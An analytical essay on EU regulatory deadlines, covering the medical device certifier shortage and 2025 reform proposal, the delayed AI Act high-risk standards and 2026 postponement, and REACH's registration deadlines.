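The certifiers would have had to work almost four times as fast to meet the deadline, even though they had already sped up a great deal. By October 2022 they had issued 1,990 certificates. That is no more than 117 a month since the regulation began to apply, less than half the pace they now expected.

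These results are rough, because old and new certificates do not match one to one. A certificate can cover a single device or a whole family of them. Some manufacturers planned to drop an old product or replace it with a new model, so its certificate did not need replacing. Some of the 1,990 new certificates were probably for products that had never had an old one. Devices that needed a notified body for the first time also added to the queue. The certifiers estimated that they could complete the move to the new rules by December 2027. If each old certificate needed one new one, that would take around 313 certificates a month, about a fifth more than they expected to issue. Their estimate left out first-time certificates, and it came from a survey of bodies that had issued around 80% of the old certificates.

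Even so, no plausible correction would rescue May 2024. The gap was a factor of four, and the uncertainties are nowhere near that large.

New certifiers could not have closed the gap either. Designation took 842 days on average, so an organisation that applied when the Commission published its proposal would have been approved around April 2025. To start work by the deadline, it would have had to apply by February 2022, and would still have needed time to assess its first devices.

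The queue had also become too long for late applicants. In October 2022, about 6,130 applications had not yet led to a certificate. At 264 certificates a month, that is 23 months of work, so a manufacturer applying then would have waited until the autumn of 2024. This estimate is too simple, because it assumes that certifiers take applications in order and approve them all. But it suggests that, about a year and a half before the deadline, a typical firm that had not yet applied could no longer be certified in time.

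### Why the certificates lapsed together

Most of the old certificates were going to lapse within five months. According to the European Commission, 4,311 would lapse in 2023 and 17,095 in the first five months of 2024. (These add up to 30 more than the Commission's total, a negligible difference.) At the certifiers' expected pace, replacing the 2024 group alone would take more than five years.

The transition rules were the cause. A certificate under the old directives could last up to five years, and notified bodies could keep issuing them until the new regulation began to apply. A manufacturer whose certificate ran out in 2022 therefore had good reason to renew it early, in the spring of 2021, and stay under the familiar rules for as long as possible. A five-year certificate issued then would have run until 2026, but the transition ended on 26 May 2024, and every certificate that had more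 than three years left when the regulation began to apply expired that day.

A rough calculation can separate the effect of this cut-off from the effect of early renewals. If all the certificates in force in May 2021 had five-year terms and manufacturers had spread their renewals evenly, about 52% would have expired by the end of 2023, leaving 48% for the final five months. The actual share was 69%. The cut-off alone would therefore have left many certificates expiring in those months, and early renewals probably account for most of the difference, although the Commission's figures do not include each manufacturer's renewal dates.

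The 2020 deferral made this worse. It moved the date of application from May 2020 to May 2021 but left the end of the transition in May 2024. Manufacturers got another year to renew under the old rules, but had three years instead of four to move to the new ones. The deferral was understandable in an emergency, but it eased the pressure in 2020 by leaving more work for 2024.

Manufacturers and notified bodies could have acted in good faith. Renewing an old certificate was lawful, cheaper than getting a new one and, given the shortage of notified bodies, often the only realistic way to keep selling. Renewals also delayed the applications under the new rules that would have revealed the size of the problem. In 2020, a notified body deciding how many assessors to hire had a modest flow of applications and a distant deadline that might move. Hiring for a peak in 2024 would have been risky because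 a postponement could leave the new staff with little to do.

### Why enforcement was implausible

A manufacturer whose certificate lapsed without a replacement could no longer place the device on the EU market. The certifiers' forecast implies that around 14,400 old certificates would have ended without a replacement if the deadline had held. Some covered products that nobody would have missed, but others covered devices that hospitals use every day, and a hospital cannot always switch to another manufacturer's implant or surgical instrument at short notice.

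The sanction would therefore have fallen partly on patients, and much of the industry could see that legislators would be reluctant to use it. Companies had also seen a smaller version of the problem between May 2021 and December 2022, when 3,509 old certificates lapsed and national authorities chose to keep the devices available temporarily rather than remove them from the market.

By late 2022, almost everyone with a say wanted more time. The European Commission listed calls for action from health professionals, patients, academics, manufacturers and the notified bodies themselves. On 5 December, Parliament's health committee asked for an urgent amendment, and four days later almost all the national governments supported one at a meeting of health ministers. The holders of the 1,990 new certificates had the motive Puller describes for defending the deadline, but the Commission did not list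 them as a separate group arguing for it.

The evidence for the shortages was weaker than the unanimity suggests. The Commission counted certificates, not devices, and did not estimate how many products hospitals would be unable to replace. Much of the information came from manufacturers and notified bodies, both of which benefited from an extension. But the capacity figures leave little doubt that a large share of the industry would have missed the deadline however hard it tried, and a government would not need to know exactly how many devices would be missing before postponing it.

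A shortage of certifiers also weakens a firm's reason to prepare, even if it expects the date to hold. In the earlier invented example, preparing cost 10 and being unready on an enforced date cost 40, so a firm prepared if it thought the chance of enforcement was above 25%. That assumed that preparing always worked. Suppose instead that a prepared firm has only a one in three chance of getting its certificate in time, close to the share of old certificates that the notified bodies expected to match with new ones by May 2024. Preparing then avoids the loss only a third of the time, so the firm will prepare only if it thinks the chance of enforcement is above 75%.

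On the other hand, a firm that expects a long queue has a reason to join it early. This probably motivated some large manufacturers with staff to spare. Smaller ones had more trouble, and in 2022 the EU funded a programme partly to help them and first-time applicants find a notified body.

The Commission singled out small and medium-sized firms as the least prepared. This fits better with a lack of money, staff and access to certifiers than with the hold-up theory, under which we would expect the largest firms to be furthest behind. The evidence isn't conclusive, because small firms can act together through trade associations, and about 90% of the companies in the industry are small or medium-sized. Still, deliberate resistance does not seem necessary to explain what happened.

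### Capacity since the extension

The certifiers have partly caught up. By October 2025, EU states had designated 51 notified bodies for devices, up from 36 in January 2023, and another 12 applications were pending. The European Commission concluded that capacity for devices was comparable to that under the old directives, and that manufacturers and other interested parties no longer saw capacity as a main problem.

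The growth came mostly from organisations that had already applied, and the extension gave them time to be designated. Designated bodies and pending applicants together numbered 62 in January 2023 and 63 in October 2025. Some applicants may have withdrawn and been replaced by others, but the extension does not seem to have attracted many new ones.

The speed of designation itself is harder to judge. The average time for device certifiers rose from 842 days in 2021 to 1,041, but the Commission also reported that the process was getting faster, with the latest successful applicants taking 745 days. Both figures can be right, because the 2021 average covered only organisations that had already finished and so left out the slow cases that later raised it. The 745 days may be too low for the same reason, since it leaves out recent applicants who are still waiting.

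Capacity for diagnostics remains less certain. In October 2025, 19 notified bodies covered diagnostics and six applications were pending. Designation had taken an average of 1,166 days. A larger share of tests needs a notified body than under the old law, and the Commission could not yet tell whether capacity would be enough. The staggered deadlines between December 2027 and December 2029 depend on those bodies.

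Certification is also slow for reasons other than the number of certifiers. BVMed, the German medical technology association, complains that manufacturers cannot predict how long an assessment will take or what it will cost, and that both have increased considerably. It also accuses notified bodies and authorities of going beyond the law in their interpretations, which differ across Europe. The Commission's evaluation partly supports these complaints. National authorities and notified bodies have over 100 guidance documents, but only about 40% of respondents to the public consultation thought the guidance made the law clearer. People with complaints are more likely to answer such consultations, so the share among all users may be higher. According to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation* (2025), the system's inefficiencies had reduced the number of devices available,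 and the costs weighed most on small firms and makers of niche products.

The five-year limit on certificates creates another problem that extra time cannot solve. If certifiers eventually replaced all 21,376 old certificates one for one, about 356 would come up for renewal every month, more than the 264 new certificates a month that they expected to issue in late 2022. This comparison exaggerates the burden, because a renewal should take less work than a first assessment. But the new certificates issued by October 2022 will expire by October 2027, so their renewals will come due while certifiers are trying to finish certifying older high-risk devices before the end of December 2027.

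### The 2025 reform proposal

On 16 December 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the rules themselves. It described the repeated extensions as "only a short-term solution" that had not dealt with the structural problems. Its list of main changes includes no further general extension. The one exception to the existing dates is for older orphan devices, which treat rare conditions or small groups of patients. Manufacturers could go on selling these after the transition if an expert panel confirmed their orphan status.

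Several of the changes would reduce the amount of work for notified bodies:

- Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Notified bodies would review devices periodically instead, with the effort depending on the risk.
- For low-to-medium-risk and medium-to-high-risk devices, a notified body would examine the technical file of one representative product from a group, a category or even a manufacturer's whole range.
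- Auditors could replace site visits with remote audits. Where there were no safety concerns, they could carry out routine audits every two years, and they would make unannounced visits only when they had a specific reason.
- Some products, including certain software and reusable surgical instruments, would move to a lower risk class.

The proposal would also replace the full re-assessment of each notified body every five years with monitoring by joint teams at least every two years. Small manufacturers would pay lower fees. The Commission estimated that all the measures together would save more than €3 billion a year. As in 2023, it did not carry out an impact assessment, this time arguing that there were no viable alternatives to its simplification measures.

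The Commission also proposed moving medical devices and diagnostics within Annex I of the AI Act, to the section for products governed mainly by their own safety laws. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements would then not apply directly to AI in a scanner or an insulin pump.

Industry broadly welcomed the plan. BVMed had called for an end to five-year certificates, a certification cycle based more on risk and evidence from devices in use, and a central body accountable for the system. MedTech Europe supported many of the proposed changes for diagnostics and asked for some to go further, according to *Euro Roundup*, a news summary from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The industry's best argument is that checking a low-risk, long-established product takes up scarce assessors who could be examining a new implant. If a shortage of certifiers' time is causing the delays,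 focusing that time on the riskiest devices should improve safety and shorten the queue.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV inspection companies, disagrees. Its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2026), lists its aims as no further extension of the transition periods and no abolition of recertification. Several TÜV companies are notified bodies and earn fees from these checks, so they have a commercial reason to defend them, but that does not make the safety argument wrong. Independent checks exist because a manufacturer may not notice or admit its own mistakes, and the breast implant scandal showed how much harm can result when a certified product changes and nobody catches it.

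Parliament's public health committee approved amendments that largely kept the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament planned to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica, *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos*, 2026). In the Council, health ministers agreed on a common position on 8 December (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*).

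The ministers' position would keep recertification for high-risk products, according to *MDR-Reform*, a statement by the German pharmaceutical industry association Pharma Deutschland. Germany, France and Denmark had wanted to abolish recertification entirely, which they estimated would save around €227 million a year. If the estimates are comparable, that is a small part of the €3 billion the Commission expected the whole package to save, so most of the savings may survive the compromise. Certifiers would still have to review the most demanding files again at each renewal.

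The TÜV association welcomed progress in the Council's position but warned of safety gaps from fewer independent checks and weaker requirements for AI. In TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement issued on the day of the ministers' decision, it proposed lighter and cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety, instead of lower requirements for everyone. This would also free up assessors, although someone would first have to determine which manufacturers qualify.

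Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a single text, and the transition for high-risk devices ends on 31 December 2027. Until they agree, manufacturers have to prepare for that date under the current rules, knowing that some of those rules are likely to become easier. A firm that has already paid for its assessment gains little from the change, while one that can prolong its application for another year may get a cheaper certificate, provided the new law arrives before the deadline and the firm's notified body still has time to do the work.

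## Late standards: the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

In 2022, medical device manufacturers knew roughly what the law required, but many couldn't get a certifier to check their products. By contrast, among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, only biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, can need an outside certifier, called a notified body. A company that sells hiring software can assess its own product, but in the summer of 2026 it still had no agreed method for doing so.

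The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as risk management, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, only in general terms. It doesn't set a maximum error rate for a CV-screening tool or specify how closely a recruiter must check the tool's rankings. Harmonised standards are supposed to turn these requirements into steps that engineers can carry out and inspectors can check.

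A standard takes a long time to become useful to a firm. Experts draft it in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. National members and other interested parties comment on the draft in a consultation called the *enquiry*, and a formal vote normally follows. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, submits it for reference in the Official Journal. Firms get the presumption of compliance only after that.

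### How the standards slipped

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards in May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. It later said that the request covered the main technical areas of that proposal. The experts therefore began working from a text that Parliament and the Council were still changing, and the final Act was not published until July 2024.

The standards were due in April 2025, which would have given firms more than a year to use them before August 2026. That month CEN and CENELEC said they were behind schedule and would probably finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). The Commission renewed its request in June, but accounts of the new deadline differ. A European Parliament briefing gives August 2025, while a timeline that CEN and CENELEC presented to the Council of the EU gives August 2026. Neither date would have helped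 firms much, because the organisations had already said they needed longer than August 2025, and the high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026.

Under the timeline shown to the Council, the first standards were due in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Even on schedule, they would have arrived at about the same time as the rules or later, and the Commission would still have had to review the standards.

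CEN and CENELEC told the Council that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium, an industry body, also described heated disputes among the hundreds of experts involved over working methods, participation rules and governance. Some of those experts work for companies that the Act will regulate, and late standards were the companies' best argument for a delay. The hold-up theory would predict deliberate slowness in this setting, but there is no good evidence of it. A large committee trying to agree on unfamiliar technical questions can be slow without anyone wanting it to be.

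In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on any draft that passed its enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as exceptional and temporary. The committee would deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so firms may have to adapt to a revised standard soon after adopting the first. The organisations also have to balance speed against openness. In November 2026 Teresa Anjinho, the EU's ombudswoman, asked the Commission for more transparency in how they develop these standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

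By October 2026 the shortcut had produced only one standard, and the others were still in development. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and its reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*), ten weeks after the high-risk duties had originally been due to start. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), the standard covers how a provider should set up and maintain its quality management system. Because it concerns the company's procedures, a firm can follow it closely and still not know how accurate its CV-screening tool has to be.

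### Authorities and certifiers

Laura Caroli, who worked on the Act's negotiation as a parliamentary adviser, thinks the debate blames the standards too much. She points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that standards are voluntary and firms can show compliance in other ways. But the law cannot work without an enforcement structure in each country, and many governments had not finished building theirs. She considers the governments' delays an even bigger factor than the missing standards.

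The legislators accepted part of this. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's amending act, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), blames late national authorities and certification arrangements as well as late standards. But a missing standard supports a postponement in a different way from a missing authority, because it makes it harder for a firm to comply. A missing authority makes it easier to get away with not complying, which hardly burdens the firm unless it wants advice or needs a certifier that the authority has not yet approved.

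Certifiers, known as notified bodies, matter most for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as lifts and toys. For these products, legislators tried to avoid the queues that built up under the medical device rules. Where the product law provides for a single application, notified bodies can now use it to seek approval under both that law and the AI Act. Existing notified bodies under those product laws may also assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months after the amendment's entry into force.

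By that wording, the temporary power ends in late January 2028, six months before the Annex I duties begin. It should help manufacturers that want early assessments. Those that wait until the final months, when demand will probably be highest judging by experience with the medical device rules, will have to rely on fully approved certifiers. Certifiers can apply for full approval at any time, so the gap need not cause trouble if enough of them apply early.

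### Eight months to move a date

In 2025 companies and some politicians called on the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act. After reports that the Commission was considering a delay, Henna Virkkunen, its vice-president for technology, argued that standards and guidelines had to be in place before the rules applied, according to Smith. Either faster standards or later rules would have met that condition. On 10 November 2025 the news service Table.Media reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2025) that the Commission's draft left the AI timetable unchanged, but the proposal the Commission published nine days later changed it.

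The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start once standards and other support were available, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead.

The postponement was part of a wider package of amendments, which Caroli called "very tricky". A bill that only moved dates might have passed quickly, as the 2023 extension for medical devices did in about ten weeks. The package took more than eight months. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but they disagreed over Annex I, the list of product laws the Act is linked to (Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). Meanwhile, August 2026 remained the legal deadline, and firms deciding whether to prepare for it had to guess how the negotiations would end.

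Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. The Council followed on 29 June, and the two institutions signed the act on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), six days before the original deadline.

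The tight schedule meant that anyone who opposed one of the other amendments risked letting the high-risk duties begin without a single harmonised standard in the Official Journal. A postponement that everybody expects to pass therefore makes it easier to pass other changes that might fail on their own. The final package moved AI in machinery mostly out of the Act and into the machinery rules, and reduced the information that some providers must give to a public register.

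The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. In recital 40 of the act, the legislators explain that standards, common specifications (technical rules the Commission can adopt if standards are missing) and other guidance were late, as were the national authorities. They say that keeping the old date would have put the effective start of the rules at risk and could have raised firms' costs significantly. They give no figure for those costs.

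Two of the late items in that list, common specifications and guidance, were the Commission's responsibility. The recital also calls on the Commission to have its support measures in place "in due time" to avoid further delays. But a recital explains a law without creating duties, so if the Commission is late again, the recital neither penalizes it nor changes the new dates.

### What stayed on schedule

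The amendment left most of the Act's timetable unchanged. The table lists the main duties and what a firm needs to meet each one.

| Duty | Applies from | Change made in 2026 | What firms depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 | None | Their own decisions |
| General-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025, enforceable a year later | None | A code of practice |
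| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | None | Their own decisions |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market got until 2 December 2026 | Marking technology |
| Ban on AI systems for making intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 | New | Safeguards against misuse |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 December 2027 | 16 months later | Standards and authorities |
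| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2028 | 12 months later | Standards, authorities and often certifiers |

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). In November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). The rest of the Act is therefore in use, and the Act's defenders can reasonably say that agreeing to delay the high-risk rules avoided a fight over everything else.

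It is hard to tell whether the split protected the other duties, because most of them were unlikely to be delayed anyway. A bank, for example, can put a notice on its chatbot without waiting for a standards committee. Marking AI-generated content takes more technical work, and it was the only other duty on firms to get extra time, a short extension only for systems already on the market. This fits the earlier point that duties are most likely to slip when they depend on other people's work. The duties for general-purpose models are a partial exception, since they took effect even though the Commission had not requested standards for them.

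The split also protected the Act's dates better than its content. Since February 2025 the Act had required firms to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. The amendment replaced this with a duty to take measures that support AI literacy. The original duty already applied and didn't depend on any standard, so the case for the postponement doesn't explain the change. Once legislators had reopened the Act to move two dates, they could bargain over every other article too.

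### The dispute over the delay

Companies and the Commission argued that nobody should have to comply with a rule before the means of complying exist. European banks welcomed the delay as a breather (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). Without standards, thousands of firms would each have to interpret the same vague phrases, and authorities in different countries might accept different interpretations. Many firms would then pay again to adapt when the standards arrived. Parliament said it postponed the rules to prevent legal uncertainty.

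This argument is strongest for duties such as testing accuracy, where a firm may not know what result is good enough. It is weaker for tasks that don't need standards from CEN and CENELEC, such as a bank listing its AI systems, documenting how they work and deciding who oversees them. To show that missing standards were the main obstacle, supporters of the delay would need evidence that most firms had finished these tasks by early 2026 and were stuck only on the rest. If many had not started them, the missing standards were partly an excuse.

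The Commission did not collect that kind of evidence. It identified companies' difficulties with the Act through workshops, according to a commentary on the European law website Jean Monnet Saar. Workshops can show what bothers firms, but they are a poor way to find out how hard firms have tried to comply. Critics also complained that there was no proper impact assessment, as with the medical device proposals of 2023 and 2025.

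Several European civil society groups, including Amnesty International and the digital rights network EDRi, made that complaint in a joint analysis that AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* summarizes. They mainly object that people will go without protection for longer while authorities and employers already use AI in policing, migration, education and the workplace. They also warn that companies will learn to treat the period before a law applies as a "second chance to weaken rules they dislike".

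The second objection resembles the economists' account of why firms wait. A firm that spent money to be ready for August 2026 gained little from it, while one that did nothing got at least another year. The delay also lets more systems escape the rules as legacy products. But the groups' claim is about what companies will do next, and a single postponement can't show that. A drop in compliance spending after November 2025 would support the claim, as would companies planning for December 2027 as if that deadline might move.

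To support the first objection, the groups would need to show that the rules would have prevented harm between August 2026 and December 2027. Keeping the date would have given little protection in a country with no authority to enforce the rules. It might still have had some effect, since many large firms comply with a law once it applies, whether or not they expect an inspection. The joint analysis makes a good case that high-risk AI is in wide use, but doesn't estimate how much harm the postponed duties would have prevented.

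The civil society groups also think that the Commission should have provided guidance, resources and timely work on standards. The two sides disagree about who should bear the consequences of its failure. Under the old date, firms would have faced uncertain and perhaps duplicated compliance work. The new date shifts the burden to people whom a badly tested system rejects for a job or a loan in the meantime.

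In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's main problems are in its design, and that the amendment "gives everyone more time to remain uncertain". The standards are meant to work across sectors as different as healthcare and law enforcement, so one that suits a hospital may be almost meaningless to a police force. Few certifiers are qualified under several laws at once. More time also does not simplify the rules, whose complexity favors companies with enough lawyers to work through them.

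Raposo calls the changes more cosmetic than real, which is a little unfair. The amendment creates a single application for certifiers and requires the Commission to request standards that combine the AI Act with the product laws. If those measures work, they would address part of her criticism, although she doubts there will be enough qualified certifiers. The civil society groups think the package changed far too much. Both criticisms can be right, because the changes the groups oppose, such as the cuts to the public register, do little to clarify the high-risk requirements.

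If she is right, many firms will still not know how to comply after the standards arrive. The first test will be whether providers in different sectors can use EN 18286 without separate guidance for each sector. That test is easy because companies have long experience with quality management standards, and the standards on risk management and accuracy will be harder tests.

### Whether the standards will meet the new date

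The risk management standard shows how little room the new timetable has. Its draft was open for public comment in Germany from 11 September to 11 November 2026, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from DIN, the German standards body. The Official Journal referenced EN 18286 a little under a year after its enquiry began. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be ready around the end of August 2027, leaving firms about three months to apply it before 2 December.

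This estimate could be too pessimistic, because the Commission has done its review once and may work faster the second time. It could also be too optimistic. EN 18286 skipped the formal vote, which a draft that fails its enquiry could not do. Risk management is also less familiar than quality management, so the experts and the Commission may disagree more. And a firm needs the whole set of standards, so its wait depends on the slowest one.

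Firms can buy the draft and start work before the text is final, at the risk of having to redo some of that work. But some of the Commission's guidance is also due late. The amendment gives it until 1 August 2027 to explain how the high-risk rules fit with other product laws. Its guidance on monitoring AI systems after their sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties start.

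The Commission is drafting fallback guidelines in case the standards miss the date again, according to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*. If the guidelines come out early enough, they could remove the main argument for a second postponement by giving firms something to work from. But they don't carry the presumption of compliance, so a firm that followed them might still have to persuade a national authority that it complied.

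## Two laws whose dates held: REACH and the GDPR

Companies waiting for an AI standard or a device certificate depended on someone else to finish first. Two earlier EU laws, REACH and the GDPR, required a lot of work but left most of it to the companies themselves, and the EU kept every date in both. REACH made the chemical industry collect safety data on substances it was already selling, and the GDPR made nearly every organization in Europe review how it handled personal data. Many firms were not ready for either law's deadlines, and some of the overdue work was done years later.

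### The REACH timetable

The basic rule of REACH is titled "No data, no market". Under *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). Without a registration, nobody may make or sell the substance in the EU. The registration is a dossier on what the substance is, what people use it for, what harm it can do and how to handle it safely.

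Applying this rule at once would have stopped much of the industry, because most chemicals in use had been on the market for decades without such a file. The legislators called these *phase-in substances* and suspended the rule for each until one of three dates. According to the law's preamble, reproduced on REACH Online's *phase-in substances* page, they did this to avoid overloading authorities and companies with work.

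| Last day to register | Phase-in substances covered, by yearly volume per company |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2010 | 1,000 tonnes or more; 100 tonnes or more if very toxic to aquatic life with possible long-term effects; 1 tonne or more if in the top two categories for causing cancer, mutations or harm to reproduction |
| 31 May 2013 | 100 tonnes or more |
| 31 May 2018 | 1 tonne or more |

Volume is counted per company, so two makers of the same solvent could have different deadlines. The larger one usually registered first and assembled the data, and the smaller one could later join that registration and pay a share of the cost. This helped a good deal at the last deadline, in 2018, when about 30% of the 10,708 substances that companies registered already had an earlier registration.

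The amount of data required also rises with volume, but companies did not have to finish the most expensive studies by the deadline. For substances of 100 tonnes or more, a company could submit a *testing proposal*, a plan for the long-term studies, and wait for ECHA's decision on it. A dossier could therefore be legally complete years before some of its most important results were available.

ECHA then checked that the dossier was complete and that the company had paid the fee. The law forbids it to judge the quality of the data at this stage. The check normally took three weeks, but for dossiers that arrived in the last two months before a deadline, ECHA had until three months after the deadline. Meanwhile the company could keep selling unless ECHA objected. Delays at ECHA therefore held up only the registration number, unlike delays at a notified body, which could take a pacemaker off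 the market.

### Pre-registration

Companies could use the later dates only if they *pre-registered* their substances, by filing a short notice of intent, between 1 June and 1 December 2008. A company that missed the window had to stop making or importing the substance until it had submitted a full dossier, according to ECHA's *Companies submitted over 2 million pre-registrations by the deadline* (2008). Only companies that reached one tonne for the first time after the window closed could pre-register late.

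The European Commission had expected 180,000 to 200,000 pre-registrations, according to Chemistry World. A week after the window closed, the count was 2.6 million, most submitted at the very end (ECHA's *List of pre-registered substances to be published by 1 January* (2008)). Companies had trouble logging in, and in late November the European Parliament (2008) asked the Commission what it was doing about it. ECHA planned to accept submissions by email if its system failed, but the window still closed at midnight on 1 December.

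In the end, 65,000 companies submitted about 2.75 million pre-registrations covering some 150,000 substances (ECHA's *List of pre-registered substances published* (2008)). They had pre-registered the entire European inventory of existing chemicals, whether or not anyone was likely to need it. Companies eventually registered only about a seventh as many substances, so most pre-registrations were options that they never used.

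Pre-registration was nearly useless for forecasting ECHA's workload, but it made companies take a formal step two years before the first big deadline or lose access to the market. It also put companies that planned to register the same substance in touch with each other, and it showed the industry early on how the authorities behaved when a REACH date became inconvenient. In the earlier model of firms learning from deferrals, keeping a date under pressure raises confidence in the next one, though nobody measured whether that happened here.

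### The contact group of 2010

Two years later, many companies that buy chemicals feared that their suppliers would not register in time. In October 2010, seven weeks before the deadline, *The impact of REACH implementation in downstream industries* (Annys, 2010) described "a lot of panic", but findings from ECHA and the industry association Cefic gave no sign that companies would miss the date.

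The slides were about the Directors' Contact Group, a committee that ECHA, the Commission and six industry associations had set up early that year. It monitored the industry's readiness and looked for solutions to hard cases. ECHA's *Summary Paper* lists 28 issues that the group discussed, several of them unrelated to extra time. The group got ECHA to freeze ten updates to its guidance from June 2010 until after the deadline, because companies complained that they could not adapt their dossiers to changing instructions. Companies could use the existing guidance and correct their dossiers later. ECHA also planned no major new version of its submission software after May.

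For companies that could not finish on time, the group used discretion that the law already gave to the authorities:

- A company that had ordered laboratory tests in good time but was still waiting for the results could submit an incomplete dossier. ECHA could take the reason into account when it set a deadline for the missing parts.
- If the company preparing the joint dossier dropped out, another member of the group had to take over. It could contact ECHA if it couldn't meet every requirement in time.
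- A company that had lost its pre-registration in a merger or split had no right to go on selling, but it could declare its situation to ECHA, and national inspectors might take that into account.

Companies had to report such problems well before the deadline and justify them in detail, according to European Rubber Journal's *EChA to support registration delays in exceptional cases* (2010). Only a few qualified, according to ECHA's *General Report 2010* (2011). The small number suggests that the arrangement worked, but it could also mean that the conditions were hard to meet. ECHA later wanted the exceptional solutions to be more workable (ECHA).

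The Directors' Contact Group's *Compilation of the four DCG Solutions* (2017) revived four of the solutions for the 2018 deadline. Firms waiting for test results had to show that they had started the tests by 31 March 2018 (Bergeson & Campbell, *REACH 2018*). Companies submitted 33,363 dossiers for that deadline and made 672 applications to use the solutions, of which ECHA accepted 576 (ECHA, *REACH 2018 registration statistics*, 2018). Fewer than 2% of the dossiers needed special treatment, so legislators had no reason to move the date.

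In 2010 ECHA also made plans for up to 75,000 dossiers. It received about 25,000, close to its central forecast. It hired 26 temporary staff, trained 75 others to step in, and automated most of the process by October. A public agency can spend money on capacity it may not need, but a private certifier has much less reason to do so when the deadline might move.

### Who registered and who didn't

By the end of the last registration period, 13,620 companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations for 21,551 substances, according to the Irish safety authority (HSA) notice *21 551 chemicals on EU market now registered*. ECHA's forecast of 90,000 registrations was almost exactly right, but ICIS's *Fewer chemicals registered than expected in EU as Reach passes final milestone* (2018) reports that the agency had once projected 30,000 substances.

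A European association of small businesses repeatedly warned that some chemicals might have gone unregistered in 2018 (Food Packaging Forum). Earlier deadlines had also left gaps. In 2010 companies did not register about 1,500 substances by the deadline, 30% of those they had planned to register (ECHA, 2011). ECHA and its partners later gathered information on more than 1,200 of them but could not find out what had happened to the rest. In 2013 companies registered 2,170 of the 3,103 substances on the list of intentions, again leaving out 30% (ECHA).

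These gaps are weaker evidence of failure than they look. In 2013 companies also registered 828 substances that nobody had put on the list, so the surveys were poor forecasts in both directions. A company might have dropped a product, cut its volume below the threshold or changed its mind. But some firms surely kept selling without registering, and the rule could stop only those that inspectors caught. In a recent EU-wide project aimed at imports, one in three of the substances checked in mixtures had no registration, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026). The project was targeted, so the rate for all imports may be lower.

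### What the dossiers lacked

ECHA's completeness check covered only whether a company had filled in every field, not the quality of the contents. From 2014, the German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency reviewed more than 3,800 dossiers for substances of 100 tonnes or more. They judged whether the data on the kinds of harm that matter most for health and the environment, called *endpoints*, met the law's requirements. BfR (2018) gave interim results, and the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020) updated those for the lower volumes.

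| Yearly volume | Compliant | Non-compliant | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tonnes or more (2018) | 31% | 32% | about 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes (2018) | 44% | 19% | about 37% |
| 100 to 1,000 tonnes (2020) | 45% | 24% | 31% |

These are averages over the endpoints, so a dossier with one bad entry could be sound in other respects. Because the "no conclusion" group is large, we cannot tell what share of all the data was adequate. In the update, the inconclusive share of the lower-volume group fell by six points between 2018 and 2020, and five of those points moved to "non-compliant". If the remaining cases were settled in the same proportions, the true failure rate would be far higher than 24%, but the hardest cases may not resemble those the assessors settled first.

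The substances with the largest volumes, made mostly by big companies, had the worst results. Their dossiers also had to contain the most data, so they had more ways to fail. For about 70% of the entries, registrants had departed from the standard tests, for example by using results for a similar substance. The law allows this, partly to spare animals, but the justifications were often insufficient. A lack of time is not the obvious cause, since a company that thought its argument was good enough would probably have submitted the same one a year later.

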